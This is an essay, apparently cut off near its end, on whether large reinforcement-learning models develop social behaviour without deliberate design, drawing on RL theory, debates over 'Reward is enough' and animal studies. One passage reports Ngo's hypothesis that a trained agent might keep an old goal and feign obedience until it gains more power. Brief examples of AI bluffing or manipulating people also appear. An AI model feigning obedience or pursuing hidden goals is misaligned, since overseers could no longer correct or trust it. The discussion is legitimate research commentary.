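# Does social behaviour emerge in large reinforcement-learning models without deliberate design?

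## What the claim says and what its terms mean

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains computer systems by trial and error. The system acts and receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts it to make rewarded actions more likely. Developers have used RL to build programs that play Go and StarCraft, to control robots and, more recently, to train the large language models behind chatbots. This work often leaves out other agents. In *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*, Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024) observe that researchers have traditionally viewed intelligence "solipsistically", as a property of single agents without social context.

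Some people claim that a large model trained by reinforcement learning will not behave socially unless its developers make choices meant to produce social behaviour. Their argument relies on a comparison with animals.

The claim usually appears in a narrower form, about whether these systems care about others. The essay *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) holds that RL produces systems that pursue their objective by any means available, and so behave ruthlessly by default. A ruthless agent might still study the people around it closely, learn from them and bargain with them, so the narrow claim could be true while the broad one is false.

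### Reinforcement learning and its parts

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes an agent that interacts with an environment. At each step the agent's policy, the rule that turns what it has observed into an action, picks something to do, and the environment responds with a new observation. A reward function assigns a number to what happened. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total:

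V = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, E is the average over chance, and γ (between 0 and 1) sets the weight given to later rewards. Murphy's example is a column of five squares in which only the bottom square gives a reward, of 1. The best policy is always to move down. With γ = 0.9, moving down is worth 1 from the square next to the goal and 0.9 from the square above that. With γ = 0, it is worth nothing from the higher square, because the agent ignores rewards beyond the next step. The developer's choice of γ can affect social behaviour, because an agent with a low γ does badly by its own measure if it does a favour that reduces its reward today and is returned next week.

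According to the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), the reward signal "defines the goal of the agent". Its formula has no term for other agents. If the reward counts only the food an agent eats, a neighbour's hunger affects training only if it changes how much the agent eats.

Two additions to this scheme come up often in the debate. An intrinsic reward is one the agent computes for itself, often to make it explore. A simple version pays a bonus for actions the agent has seldom tried, so a robot with no task still opens cupboards. An auxiliary loss is a second training objective alongside the reward. Ndousse, Eck and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, explain why it can matter. Suppose an agent must find a key, open a door and reach a goal, with no reward until the goal. It watches an expert open the door but never gets through.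 The standard update multiplies each adjustment by the total reward that followed, which is zero, so the agent learns nothing from the demonstration. If the agent is also trained to predict the next observation, it doesn't expect the door to open, so the prediction error is large and the network changes.

In multi-agent RL, the environment contains other agents, which may also be learning. The agents' rewards can be opposed, as in chess, or identical, as in a team that shares one score, or they can partly conflict. Murphy's example of partial conflict is the prisoner's dilemma. If both prisoners stay silent, each serves one year, and if both inform on each other, each serves three. If only one informs, he goes free and the other serves five. Each prisoner does better by informing, whatever the other does, but if both inform, they end up worse off than if both had stayed silent. This makes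 the game a social dilemma.

The simplest training method here is independent learning, in which each agent runs an ordinary single-agent algorithm and treats the other agents as part of its environment. This is difficult because the environment keeps changing as the other agents learn.

Language models first go through pretraining, in which developers train a network to predict the next word of human-written text. For example, training raises the probability of "Rome" after "the capital of Italy is". RL comes later, usually in one of two forms. With human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and its score serves as the reward. With verifiable rewards, a program checks the answer. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the simplest version, in which the reward is 1 if the final answer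 matches the known one and 0 if it does not. *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes RL in both alignment and reasoning training, and even in pretraining. Developers commonly add a penalty for moving far from the pretrained model, so RL on a language model revises a policy that human text has already shaped.

"Large RL model" therefore covers both large networks trained on reward alone and large networks trained on a lot of text before reinforcement learning.

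### Four kinds of social behaviour

In an encyclopedia article on animal social behaviour, Rubenstein and Rubenstein (2024) count aggressive interactions as social, along with cooperative and altruistic ones. They also note that no animal is completely asocial, since all must meet to breed, but few are highly social. So even for animals, whether they are social is a poor yes-or-no question. For machines, it helps to separate four kinds of social behaviour.

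| Kind | What it consists of | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from others | Gaining a skill or information by observing or interacting with other agents | A fish finds safe food by going where other fish gather |
| Strategic dealing | Predicting what others will do and acting on the prediction | A card player bluffs an opponent who folds easily |
| Group patterns | Regularities of a population, such as conventions and hierarchies | Everyone drives on the left |
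| Caring about others | Another's welfare, company or approval is rewarding in itself | A parent feeds a child and expects nothing back |

Ndousse and colleagues stress that a novice can learn a task by watching a self-interested expert who has no reason to teach, and that the novice needs no reward for copying. Caring about others differs in kind from learning from them, because it depends on the purpose of an agent's behaviour, and the same behaviour can serve more than one purpose.

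Suppose an agent shares food only while sharing increases its own expected reward. When it gives away a meal, it loses 1 unit of reward and a hungry receiver gains 3. Its neighbour plays tit-for-tat, copying each day what the agent did the day before. If the chance of meeting again tomorrow is p, a gift today loses the agent 1 unit and returns 3p on average, so (ignoring γ) the agent shares as long as p is above one third. It looks generous for months, but stops sharing when the neighbour prepares to leave and p drops to zero.

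This agent deals competently with its neighbour, but its reward does not include the neighbour's gains. Suppose a developer changes the reward so that the agent also receives a fraction w of whatever the neighbour gains. The agent now shares on the last day, with no prospect of repayment, whenever 3w is greater than 1. Before then, agents with the original and changed rewards may behave identically, so the difference may show only when sharing can no longer be repaid.

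Group patterns and strategic dealing can also occur separately. If fifty such agents in one field all share food and all refuse it to anyone who did not share the day before, they have a convention, but none of them needs to model any other. Each may have learned only that food left by the tree in the evening is followed by food in the morning, which is the sort of thing independent learning can pick up. Conversely, two shrewd traders who meet once can model each other perfectly without forming a convention. *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Rachum, Nakar and colleagues, 2024) reports pecking orders among RL agents, which is evidence about group patterns but not about whether any of the agents cares about another.

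### Where design can enter

Developers can put sociality into a system at four places: the reward, the learner, the surroundings and the data.

The most direct way to design social behaviour is through the reward. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) lists several attempts. One team punished foraging agents for eating more than their fair share. Another penalised agents whose rewards differed too much from the rest of the group's. The paper's own proposal is to reward agents for influencing what others do. Such rewards may not produce the intended behaviour, though. Murphy warns that a football-playing agent rewarded for contact with the ball might touch it over and over instead of playing to win, and a reward for friendly-looking contact could fail in the same way.

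The learner is the network together with the rule that updates it. LOLA, a method described in the same 2018 paper, has each agent take into account how its own policy will change what the other agents learn. This builds a social assumption into the learning rule and leaves the reward unchanged.

Deliberate design can include an agent's environment, which is easy to overlook. Ndousse and colleagues built a game called Goal Cycle, in which agents must visit identical-looking tiles in a hidden order and lose reward for mistakes. They deliberately made it hard to learn by exploring alone and added visible cues of which agents were doing well, because people and animals copy most under those conditions. What an agent can see is also a design choice. *Social learning spontaneously emerges by searching optimal heuristics with deep reinforcement learning* (2022) reports that agents that pursue only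 payoff come to learn socially, provided they interact enough and can observe enough about others.

Data matters wherever a system learns from records of behaviour. Cicero, a program that plays the seven-player negotiation game Diplomacy, first imitated human games and then refined its play with RL. Human feedback on language models involves both data and reward, because raters' comparisons are the data used to train a model that supplies the reward. This feedback counts as design effort whenever developers use it to change how the language model treats people.

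The word "emergent" in a paper's title doesn't establish that the behaviour arose without deliberate design. Ndousse and colleagues use it for behaviour that appeared after they had shaped both the learner and its surroundings to encourage it, as they acknowledge, though they did not reward the learner for copying.

### Choices made for another reason

Every training run involves hundreds of choices. If any choice that contributes to social behaviour counts as design effort, the claim is trivially true. It is informative only if design effort means choices made in order to produce social behaviour. Some ordinary engineering decisions are hard to classify under this definition.

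A company might train one robot to clear a warehouse, then add a second to finish sooner, without intending any social behaviour. Each robot's results now depend on the other's policy, and a robot that anticipates which aisle its partner will take gets more reward than one that keeps getting blocked. The robots may begin to deal with each other strategically, and perhaps develop a convention about who gives way. Developers also routinely run many separate copies of a simulation in parallel to gather experience faster, but this has no such effect because the copies never meet.

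Human text is the case with the largest practical consequences. Developers use it because it is abundant and because models learn a great deal from predicting it. *On the Unexpected Abilities of Large Language Models* (Nolfi, 2023) explains how social skill can develop as a by-product. A model predicts what a character in a story will say next more accurately if it tracks what that character wants and which events the character knows about. Training to reduce prediction error can therefore lead a model to represent other minds, even if no developer intended it. Because humans are intensely social, their text also contains a good deal of social behaviour before developers make any decision about it.

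Curiosity can also produce behaviour that looks social, though less obviously. Suppose a developer adds an intrinsic reward for observations the agent cannot yet predict, hoping that it will explore a maze. The agent soon learns to predict the walls, but another agent that moves and is itself learning stays unpredictable for much longer, so the curious agent may spend its time near others. This looks like a preference for company, but it is doubtful that it amounts to a social motive, since an unpredictable machine might attract the agent just as well.

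Each of these cases would count against the claim, because social behaviour would appear without design effort. A defender can fairly reply that some ingredient was still necessary, such as a partner, a body of text or a curiosity bonus. But this reply defends a weaker thesis, that social behaviour has causes and developers sometimes supply them by accident.

The boundary is awkward to apply because it depends on the developer's intention, which the code does not show. Ndousse and colleagues added a next-observation loss that makes no reference to other agents. It counts as design effort in their project because they added it to help social learning, but the same code would not count in a project about sparse rewards. For any given experiment, the more useful test is whether a developer with no interest in sociality would plausibly have made the same choice. Such a developer could easily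 have chosen to pretrain on text but would not plausibly have added a fine for eating more than one's fair share.

In language models, it is also hard to tell what RL itself contributed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes reasoning behaviours that arise during RL without anyone programming them in. Murphy reports that many researchers dispute this reading, arguing that such reasoning was already in the base model's training text and that RL amplified it. In one test, RL failed to produce these patterns in a base model that lacked them. A chatbot's considerate behaviour could likewise come from its training text, from the raters, or from RL on an unrelated task, and only comparing the model before and after each stage can separate these sources. RL can also make a model less considerate. Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans report in *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs* that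 training a model for payoff in a prisoner's dilemma made it more selfish on other tasks.

### Why the claim says "large"

Few would dispute that a tiny network trained to balance a pole will be asocial. The claim matters for very large models because abilities that no one trained for have appeared in them, and social behaviour might be another. The dispute is over whether scale alone would produce it.

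Nolfi gives some reason for caution about extrapolating in either direction. A language model's overall prediction error falls smoothly and predictably as the model, data and computation grow, but it is much harder to predict which specific abilities will appear at a given size. He also argues that a skill is less likely to develop the more indirectly it is linked to what a system is rewarded for. On his account, language models still developed skills only indirectly linked to prediction because prediction error is an unusually informative signal, and written language is unusually predictable and available in vast amounts. An RL agent with a sparse reward has none of those advantages, however many parameters it has.

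More computing power does not help much in a small, unchanging world, either. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues point out that an RL agent in simulation can generate unlimited experience, but in such a world it settles into repeating the same actions and stops learning. A solitary agent also has no one to respond to, however large the model. For learning from others, strategic dealing and group patterns, the fair question is therefore what a large model does when others are present in its surroundings or its data.

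The available evidence is poorly suited to this question. Most controlled experiments, where researchers know exactly what they put in, use small networks. The agents of Ndousse and colleagues, for example, are convolutional networks with a recurrent memory that play in a grid world, and they are far smaller than language models with hundreds of billions of parameters. A positive result at that size is informative because it shows that the behaviour does not need scale, but a negative result is weaker evidence because a larger network might still succeed. Nearly all of the biggest models have been trained on human text, so when one of them behaves socially, it is hard to tell whether its size or its training text is responsible.

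## The argument that social behaviour must be designed in

The argument for the broad claim has four premises. This is a reconstruction, since most writers defend or attack one part at a time.

1. Reinforcement learning produces only behaviour that pays under the training reward.
2. Ordinary training does not pay for social behaviour.
3. Animals show that intelligence can exist without sociality, and that sociality had to be selected for.
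4. Developers will not supply an equivalent of that selection unless they try.

The conclusion is that a large RL model will not behave socially unless its developers set out to make it social.

The argument depends mainly on premises 1 and 2. A robot that earns a point for every box it stacks in an empty warehouse gains nothing by learning about people, so training does not encourage it to. Premise 3 answers the objection that any sufficiently intelligent system becomes social anyway. If some clever animals live mostly alone, intelligence does not always lead to social behaviour. The argument also needs premise 4, a prediction about developers, because natural selection made animals social without anyone intending it, and something in the way developers build AI might do the same.

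Premise 1 is too strong as it stands. Jiao and colleagues used a prisoner's dilemma to train a language model to be selfish, and the model also behaved selfishly in the Dictator Game, in which one player alone decides how to divide a sum with another. The training reward did not cover that game. A defender can weaken the premise to say that RL produces the behaviour it rewards, plus whatever generalises from that behaviour to other situations. Selfishness generalised here, which suits the argument, but cooperation might also generalise if training rewarded it.

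Premise 3 has some support from biology. According to Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, animals that cooperate rely on inborn hormonal and neural systems for forming bonds, rather than learning to cooperate from scratch. A commenter in *nature less than nurture for ais*, a discussion on the online forum LessWrong, similarly argues that most children play with their peers because their brains contain a drive to play, and that adults rarely have to force them. Both points concern the wish for company and attachment, so they are more relevant to caring about others than to strategic dealing.

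### Social intelligence as a by-product of reward

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) defend the opposing view in *Reward is enough*. They propose that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as helping an agent maximise reward in its environment. Their hypothesis is that, in a rich enough environment, maximising any of many different rewards will produce an ability, even if the reward isn't defined in terms of that ability. This is stronger than the trivial claim that developers can get any behaviour by rewarding it.

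One of their examples is a squirrel whose only reward is relief from hunger. To stay fed, it has to recognise good nuts, remember where it hid them and mislead other squirrels about the hiding places. Another is a kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness, which would do better if it could persuade young children to make less mess. Even an agent that gets one point for each round pebble it collects might learn to persuade people to help, or to build a corporation that collects pebbles.

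Silver and colleagues define social intelligence as the ability to understand other agents and interact with them effectively. Researchers often formalise this in game theory as an equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. Silver and colleagues instead take one agent's point of view and treat the others as part of its environment, as independent learning does. They argue that an agent that can anticipate and influence the others can usually collect more reward, so maximising reward will produce social intelligence in environments that call for it, for instance because they contain animals or humans.

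They compare an adaptive agent to a jammed door that opens only on the nth attempt, since the response of each depends on what came before. Other agents that are also learning can exploit a predictable agent, so an agent may do better by bluffing, hiding information or acting partly at random.

The agent may even do better than an equilibrium strategy by exploiting other agents' mistakes. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy is to play each move a third of the time, which breaks even on average against any opponent. But if an opponent plays rock half the time and splits the rest evenly, an agent that always plays paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter. With one point for a win and minus one for a loss, it averages a gain of a quarter of a point per round, without any separate reward for studying its opponent.

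This contradicts premise 2, that ordinary training does not reward social behaviour, in any environment where other agents affect the reward. It does not contradict premise 1, because the hypothesis doesn't require training to produce unrewarded behaviour. The squirrel bluffs because bluffing protects its food. Premise 2 still holds in the empty warehouse.

Silver and colleagues are also more confident about strategic dealing than about learning from others, where they only "speculate" that reward could be enough. In their example, a baby watching its mother has to relate her body to its own and copy her choice of food rather than her muscle movements, with no separate record of her actions to learn from. They do not claim that reward would make an agent care about anyone for their own sake. The social behaviour in their examples always serves another goal, so the kitchen robot has a reason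 to charm the children only while doing so helps keep the kitchen clean.

### Whether training finds what pays

Even if social behaviour would earn more reward, an agent may never discover this. Silver and colleagues offer no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need, and they accept that learning will fail in some artificial environments. They conjecture that powerful agents in complex environments will succeed in practice.

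Ndousse and colleagues give a reason to doubt that social behaviour emerges without deliberate design, at least for learning from others in small networks. In most circumstances, their standard RL agents did not learn from the experts around them until the researchers changed the environment and the learner.

Leibo, Hughes and colleagues note in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (2019) that useful complex behaviour is very unlikely to appear by chance, and that the problem becomes exponentially worse when two or more agents must explore jointly. For example, if two agents each try the right action once in a hundred attempts, but must do so at the same time to succeed, they will succeed by chance once in 10,000 attempts. Four agents would succeed once in 100 million.

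A defender of the original argument can therefore amend premise 2 to say that ordinary training does not lead to social behaviour, either because such behaviour doesn't increase reward or because agents never learn that it does. *Reward is enough* is a much weaker objection to this amended premise. But the amended premise depends on the learning algorithm and the amount of experience, and developers can improve both without trying to produce social behaviour.

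### Objections to "Reward is enough"

Roitblat (2021), in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence*, finds the hypothesis too vague to mean much. In his reading, it defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, measures success by reward, and then explains intelligence by reward maximisation. He compares this to the character in Molière who says opium causes sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

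Roitblat's complaint applies to the passage about social behaviour, though he does not discuss that topic specifically. If an environment "needs" social intelligence only in the sense that no agent can score well without it, then the best-scoring agent will have it by definition. To make the claim testable, someone would have to say in advance which environments need social intelligence and how much training should suffice.

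His other objection is that reward selects among behaviours but cannot create them. A mouse put in a cave does not learn to fly and navigate by sonar like a bat. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered Go and chess, received rewards only for winning and losing, but Roitblat points out that its designers also gave it the rules, a representation of the possible moves and a way to play against itself. Social behaviour therefore depends on the actions available to an agent. No reward will teach it to negotiate if it has no way to send a signal. However, a language model trained on human text already has many social behaviours for RL to select from.

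Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022) address social behaviour in *Scalar reward is not enough*. They accept that reward drives intelligence but object to a scalar reward, which is a single number. They would use a vector, with a separate score for each objective. An agent among competitors has to weigh its present goal against how its actions will affect what opponents do later. Cooperating agents need a compromise they will all accept. An agent that wants to persuade a partner may also want to keep the partner's trust.

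Vamplew and colleagues point out that a weighted sum of objectives can miss good compromises. Suppose three possible deals give two partners 10 and 0, 0 and 10, or 4 and 4. If the weights add up to 1, the even deal always scores 4 and the better of the two lopsided deals scores at least 5, so no choice of weights selects the even deal. But if the reward is the smaller of the two partners' gains, the even deal scores 4 and the others score 0. The example therefore shows a problem with adding objectives up, and some other single number might still work. Vamplew and colleagues reply that no single number can represent certain preferences, such as putting one objective strictly ahead of another.

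They also note that ordinary games always have a Nash equilibrium, while games with vector payoffs may have none. This shows that the two settings differ mathematically, but it does little to weaken the argument of Silver and colleagues, who had already declined to define social intelligence by equilibria.

The disagreement is narrower than the titles suggest. Vamplew and colleagues accept that scalar reward is enough for imitation and for agents to develop a language of their own, but they doubt that it accounts for the full complexity of human language. One of their examples supports the view that reward produces strategic dealing. In a market where software agents trade home-generated electricity for households, an agent might find that bluff bids maximise its reward. Vamplew and colleagues regard this as unacceptable, and object that reward can produce unwanted social behaviour. *On the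 universal definition of intelligence* (2026) repeats the objection to scalar reward in a comparison of definitions.

Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, argues that a kitchen robot that only maximises cleanliness could get rid of the utensils, the pets and the children. To prevent this, designers have to impose prohibitions from outside, he says, because the robot cannot safely learn them by trial and error. His argument is close to the narrow form of the claim, that concern for others will be missing unless someone supplies it.

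He also argues that reward cannot explain rules, norms and customs, since breaking a rule can be rewarding. But enforcement can make obeying the better choice. A fisherman who gains 5 by overfishing and risks a fine of 20 does better by obeying if the wardens catch more than one offender in four. Someone has to pay for the wardens, though, and each fisherman would rather leave that to the others. Leibo and colleagues call this the second-order free rider problem. They cite an experiment in which some agents learned to punish others who took too much of a shared resource, but its designers had built a penalty for unequal rewards into the training, so it does not show that norms can arise from self-interest alone.

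Glukhov's example of capuchin monkeys is weaker. They give false alarm calls to take food from others, and he argues that a single reward cannot reconcile the monkey's gain with the harm to the group. But a food reward would encourage this lying, and the liar's reward need not include the group's loss. His point about commitment is stronger. People keep up friendships and marriages even when leaving would apparently benefit them more, whereas an agent that shares food only to get something in return stops sharing when its neighbour is about to move away.

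### Whether training resembles evolution or a lifetime

Premise 3 relies on a comparison between animals and RL models, but the same comparison can also be used against the claim that social behaviour must be designed in. Silver and colleagues suggest that reproductive success can be seen as a reward signal that drove the emergence of natural intelligence. On this reading, evolution rewarded animals for leaving offspring, and some of them became highly social without a separate reward for friendliness.

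Vamplew and colleagues separate evolution from the learning an animal does during its life. Evolution optimises for reproduction, but the animal has several inborn goals, including food, water, social bonding and contact with its young, and may have no idea of reproduction as a goal. If RL training corresponds to learning within a lifetime, somebody has to provide the inborn goals before training starts.

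Silver and colleagues accept that some knowledge may have to be built in. For example, a newborn gazelle may have to run from a lion before it has had any chance to learn about lions. They write that such knowledge arises "through evolution in natural agents and by design in artificial agents". They do not extend this to social motives, but someone who argues that social behaviour must be designed in could.

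RL is not exactly like either evolution or learning. It can build complex abilities from a random starting point, as evolution did, but it usually changes a single network through that network's own rewards, as learning does. Evolution favoured parental care because offspring carry their parents' genes, so helping a child counted towards the parent's own reproductive success. An ordinary RL agent's reward has no such term. Strategic dealing does not depend on kinship, because predicting a rival that competes for the same food is useful in both evolution and RL. The comparison with animals therefore gives more support to the claim that caring must be designed in than to the same claim about bluffing or bargaining.

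### Other agents as a route to capability

Premise 4 is that developers will not supply an equivalent of natural selection for sociality unless they try. Several researchers argue that putting agents among other agents makes them more capable, which gives developers a reason to do it apart from sociality.

Leibo and colleagues illustrate this with a solitaire version of Go. One player places black stones on a 19-by-19 board to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge, and a player who has found it has nothing left to learn. Adding a second player who places white stones turns the game into Go, which has occupied people for millennia. Without other agents, developers have to keep inventing new environments by hand, a bottleneck known as the "problem problem".

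Their alternative is an autocurriculum, a series of challenges that agents create for one another as they adapt. When one player finds a new attack, the other has to learn a better defence, which makes the attack less useful. Both players keep meeting new situations just by pursuing reward, with no bonus for exploring. Self-play, in which a program trains against versions of itself, also keeps the difficulty about right. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues explain that a beginner training only against a grandmaster would never win, so it would never get a reward to learn from.

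Autocurricula do not always produce continued progress. In a game like rock-paper-scissors, agents can give up one strategy for another and later return to it. Developers can reduce this cycling by keeping a varied set of older versions as opponents. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues add that in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the variety of strategies shrinks as skill increases. They expect sustained innovation to need richer interactions, including cooperation and social learning. If they are right, even developers who care only about capability will have a reason to go beyond simple contests.

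They also argue that current models, which have learned from an enormous but fixed record of human activity, are limited in what they can discover. For example, an algorithm trained on all human knowledge before the double-slit experiment, which helped to launch quantum physics, could not have predicted the result. To go further, they argue, systems must produce new data, and interacting agents do so because each one changes what the others experience.

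In *Multi-agent safety*, Ngo (2020) considers it fairly plausible that artificial general intelligence will come from training many agents together in large simulated worlds. Agents that compete for virtual food might invent ways of communicating or form coalitions, and researchers would care far more about those skills than about the food. Because the skills are hard to recognise and reward directly, he expects researchers to choose rewards that matter little in themselves but encourage competition and cooperation.

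Ngo concludes that the reward function will not directly encourage the most interesting behaviour of such agents. This is compatible with premise 1 as long as coalitions bring in more food. But he also thinks that a goal can outlast the training that made it useful. An agent might spend most of its training amassing resources and then get a little extra training to run a company. It could drop the old goal, or keep it and feign obedience until it has more power. Ngo thinks it is more likely to keep the goal, and he expects coalition-building to persist in the same way. An agent that sought coalitions for their own sake would have something like a social motive, though it need not care what happened to its partners.

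### Refuting the claim or meeting its condition

These arguments suggest that developers have reason to train models among other agents, but they do not establish that developers will. If developers do, how this affects the claim that social behaviour must be designed in depends on their reasons for doing so.

A company might add rivals to a simulated world because its agent has stopped improving. A developer with no interest in sociality could easily make that choice, so the choice does not count as design effort. If the agent then learns to bluff and bargain, premise 4 is false, and the broad claim is false for strategic dealing. If another company adds the same rivals because it wants to sell a program that negotiates, the case falls under the claim's "unless" exception, even though the training could be identical.

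Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues recommend letting some social mechanisms emerge and engineering others, such as a module for social learning. Building that module is plainly design effort. The researchers in Ngo's prediction are harder to classify, because they want competition and cooperation only as a means to general intelligence. They still choose the reward partly to get social behaviour, so under a strict reading they meet the condition and the claim holds. But the claim is then much weaker as a warning, because if pursuing capability reliably leads developers to make this effort, nobody needs to urge them to make it.

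The argument from capability does not extend to caring about others. A rival or trading partner can make training more productive whether or not the agent values their welfare. An agent could become an excellent negotiator this way and still be as ruthless as the essay *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* predicts.

Ngo proposes putting human instructions into the simulated world, rewarding agents heavily for obeying them, and making the instructions conflict often with what the agents already want. This would be deliberate design and would not rely on good motives appearing on their own, but it aims at obedience rather than concern for others. A commenter on his post doubts that it would instil even obedience, since agents that already want to survive and gather resources might learn to obey only because obeying helps them do both.

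## What social and solitary animals show

According to Premise 3, intelligence can exist without sociality, and sociality appears only where natural selection has favoured it. The comparison also depends on solitary animals lacking social abilities, an assumption researchers have tested directly.

### Intelligence without group living

According to one influential theory, social life made some animals intelligent. The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey argued in *The Social Function of Intellect* (1976) that primates are cleverer than finding food requires, and that they need the extra intelligence to deal with one another. A monkey in a group has to keep track of allies and rivals, who are also keeping track of it. Robin Dunbar's social brain hypothesis, which he reviewed in 1998, builds on the observation that monkeys and apes living in larger groups tend to have larger brains. If all intelligence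 had arisen this way, the first half of premise 3 would be false.

The correlation between brain size and group size doesn't hold in other kinds of animal, according to a 2021 letter in the review Inference. In birds, larger brains are associated with pair-bonding and parenting. Among whales and dolphins, species that live in tightly knit groups have larger brains than those that gather in very large pods. These findings led supporters to restate the hypothesis in terms of social relationships in general.

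The primate evidence is also disputed. DeCasien, Williams and Higham compared more than 140 species in *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality* (2017). Fruit eaters had brains about a quarter larger than those of leaf eaters of similar body size, and once the researchers took diet into account, group size added little. Fruit is scattered and ripens at different times, so an animal that lives on it may need a better memory. Fruit also contains more energy than leaves, so it may fuel a larger brain. The correlation cannot show which explanation is right, but neither depends on social life.

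The cultural brain hypothesis is an attempt to explain both patterns. It assumes that bigger brains store more information but use more energy, and that the information helps an animal survive. An animal can learn by trial and error or from others, so there are two routes to a large brain. On the social route, a bigger brain allows more useful behaviours, more animals survive, the group grows, and each animal has more to copy. Large groups are then partly a result of large brains. On the asocial route, brain size and group size should be unrelated, and animals should mature quickly, because a long childhood is less useful with nobody to learn from. A species that moved from the asocial route to the social one might evolve a smaller brain, since copying takes less energy to get the same information.

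The evidence from African mole-rats fits the asocial route so far. The species live in similar surroundings, but some are strictly solitary while others form colonies organised almost like those of ants, and the solitary species have larger brains. According to the letter in Inference, nobody has yet tested whether the solitary species also grow up faster, as the hypothesis predicts.

The behaviour of octopuses is good evidence that a flexible problem-solver need not live in a group. Octopuses live mostly alone, and some eat one another. Many octopuses and their relatives live for only a year or two and die soon after breeding, so the young have little chance to learn from their parents. Yet between them, these species use tools, play, camouflage themselves and change their hunting methods to suit the prey. Brain size is a poor basis for comparing octopuses with mammals, because most of an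 octopus's nerve cells are outside its brain.

Benson-Amram and colleagues (2016), in *Brain size predicts problem-solving ability in mammalian carnivores*, gave a latched box of food to 140 zoo animals from 39 species. Bears, which are mostly solitary, opened it most often. Across species, success increased with brain size relative to body size, but not with group size.

The first half of premise 3 is well supported if sociality means living in groups, but much less secure if it means dealing with other agents at all. An octopus hunts animals that try to escape and hides from animals that try to eat it, and it does both better if it can predict what another creature will do. Its relatives the cuttlefish also deceive rivals of their own species. A small male may imitate a female to avoid a fight, and in one species a male shows courtship colours on the side facing a female and female colours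 on the side facing a rival. These displays may be largely inborn, so they don't prove that a cuttlefish works out what its rival believes. Octopuses and cuttlefish have always developed in environments with other animals, so we cannot tell from their intelligence what a learner would be like if it never met another agent.

### Solitary species that learn from others

If social learning were an adaptation to group living, solitary species should be poor at it. *Social learning in a non-social reptile (Geochelone carbonaria)* (Wilkinson, Kuenstner and colleagues, 2010) tested this with red-footed tortoises, which don't care for their young. *Social Learning in the Red-Footed Tortoise (Geochelone carbonaria)* (Künstner, 2010), a master's thesis by one of the researchers, describes the experiment in detail.

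A tortoise stood outside a V-shaped fence and could see a bowl of melon on the other side. To reach the food, the animal had to walk away from it, go round the end of the fence and come back. Four tortoises had twelve attempts each, and none succeeded. Künstner then trained one of them as a demonstrator, which took six weeks. Before each of their own attempts, four other tortoises watched it walk round to the right and eat. All four reached the food at least once, two of them on their first try. Künstner rearranged the bark on the floor after each demonstration so they couldn't follow a scent trail.

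The tortoises that watched the demonstrator seem to have learned that they could get round the fence, rather than the demonstrator's particular route. Three quarters of their successful detours were to the right, but one tortoise succeeded only by going left.

Luck is an unlikely explanation, even with only eight animals. If watching made no difference and four of the eight happened to be able to solve the problem, a random split would put all four in the watching group only once in 70 times. That figure is rough, because Künstner also matched the groups for size.

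In a follow-up experiment, three of the tortoises that had failed alone watched twelve demonstrations each and still never reached the food. Künstner suggests that they had already learned that the bowl was out of reach, and that the demonstrations were too weak to undo this. If so, the tortoises can learn from others, but what they have learned alone easily overrides it. The tortoises had also been living in shared enclosures, so they were less solitary than is usual for their species. This experience of other tortoises might have helped them learn from demonstrations, even though they had not evolved for group life.

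Similar evidence comes from bearded dragons, which are mostly solitary lizards. The review *Cold-blooded culture?* reports that all eight animals that watched another lizard open a sliding door went on to open it. The review also notes that wild bearded dragons perch within sight of their neighbours, so they may have had more use for social learning than the word "solitary" suggests.

The evidence from octopuses is weaker. In *Observational Learning in Octopus vulgaris*, Fiorito and Scotto (1992) let untrained octopuses watch trained ones choose between a red ball and a white ball. When tested alone, the watchers consistently attacked the ball they had seen the others attack, and they learned this faster than the demonstrators had. The experimenters had trained the demonstrators by hiding a piece of fish behind the correct ball and giving a 12-volt shock for attacking the wrong one (Boal,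 1996, *A Review of Simultaneous Visual Discrimination as a Method of Training Octopuses*).

Critics pointed out that octopuses may already prefer red balls. In the researchers' own tests, untrained animals chose red 53 per cent of the time on the first day and 78 per cent on the fifth. This makes it hard to tell what the watchers learned from demonstrators that chose red. The objection is weaker for the watchers that saw white chosen, because they then chose white themselves, against the usual preference.

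According to Künstner, the demonstrators received no food or shock while the other octopuses watched. Biederman and Davey also objected in 1993 that a watcher learning by association should therefore have concluded that attacking the ball achieved nothing, and ignored it. Others doubted that the octopuses had learned to choose a particular ball, since seeing an attack might simply have drawn their attention to it.

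Boal had a more basic worry, that experimenters could have influenced the octopus's choice without realising, because they usually held the objects by hand in its view. When she hid behind barriers in her own experiments with shells, using another octopus species, she found no evidence that the animals learned which shell to choose. The famous example of this problem is Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but, as an essay in Asterisk recounts, was reading the faces of the people who asked the questions. If octopuses do something similar, the earlier experiment is weak evidence that they learn from other octopuses, but it would mean that a solitary animal had picked up useful information from a human.

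### Whether social learning needs its own machinery

In *What's Social About Social Learning?*, Heyes argues that solitary animals can learn from others because animals use the same learning mechanisms for what they see others do as for what they find out alone. These mechanisms are associative, meaning that they link events when one predicts another, and they did not evolve specifically for social life.

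One of her arguments is that learning from others and learning alone go together. A survey of 62 primate species found a strong correlation between the two abilities, even after allowing for body size, brain size and the amount of research on each species. If they depended on separate mechanisms that evolved independently, a species could easily be good at one and bad at the other. Among pigeons, the individuals that were quicker to learn how to unplug a test tube by watching another pigeon were also quicker to work out a seed box for themselves.

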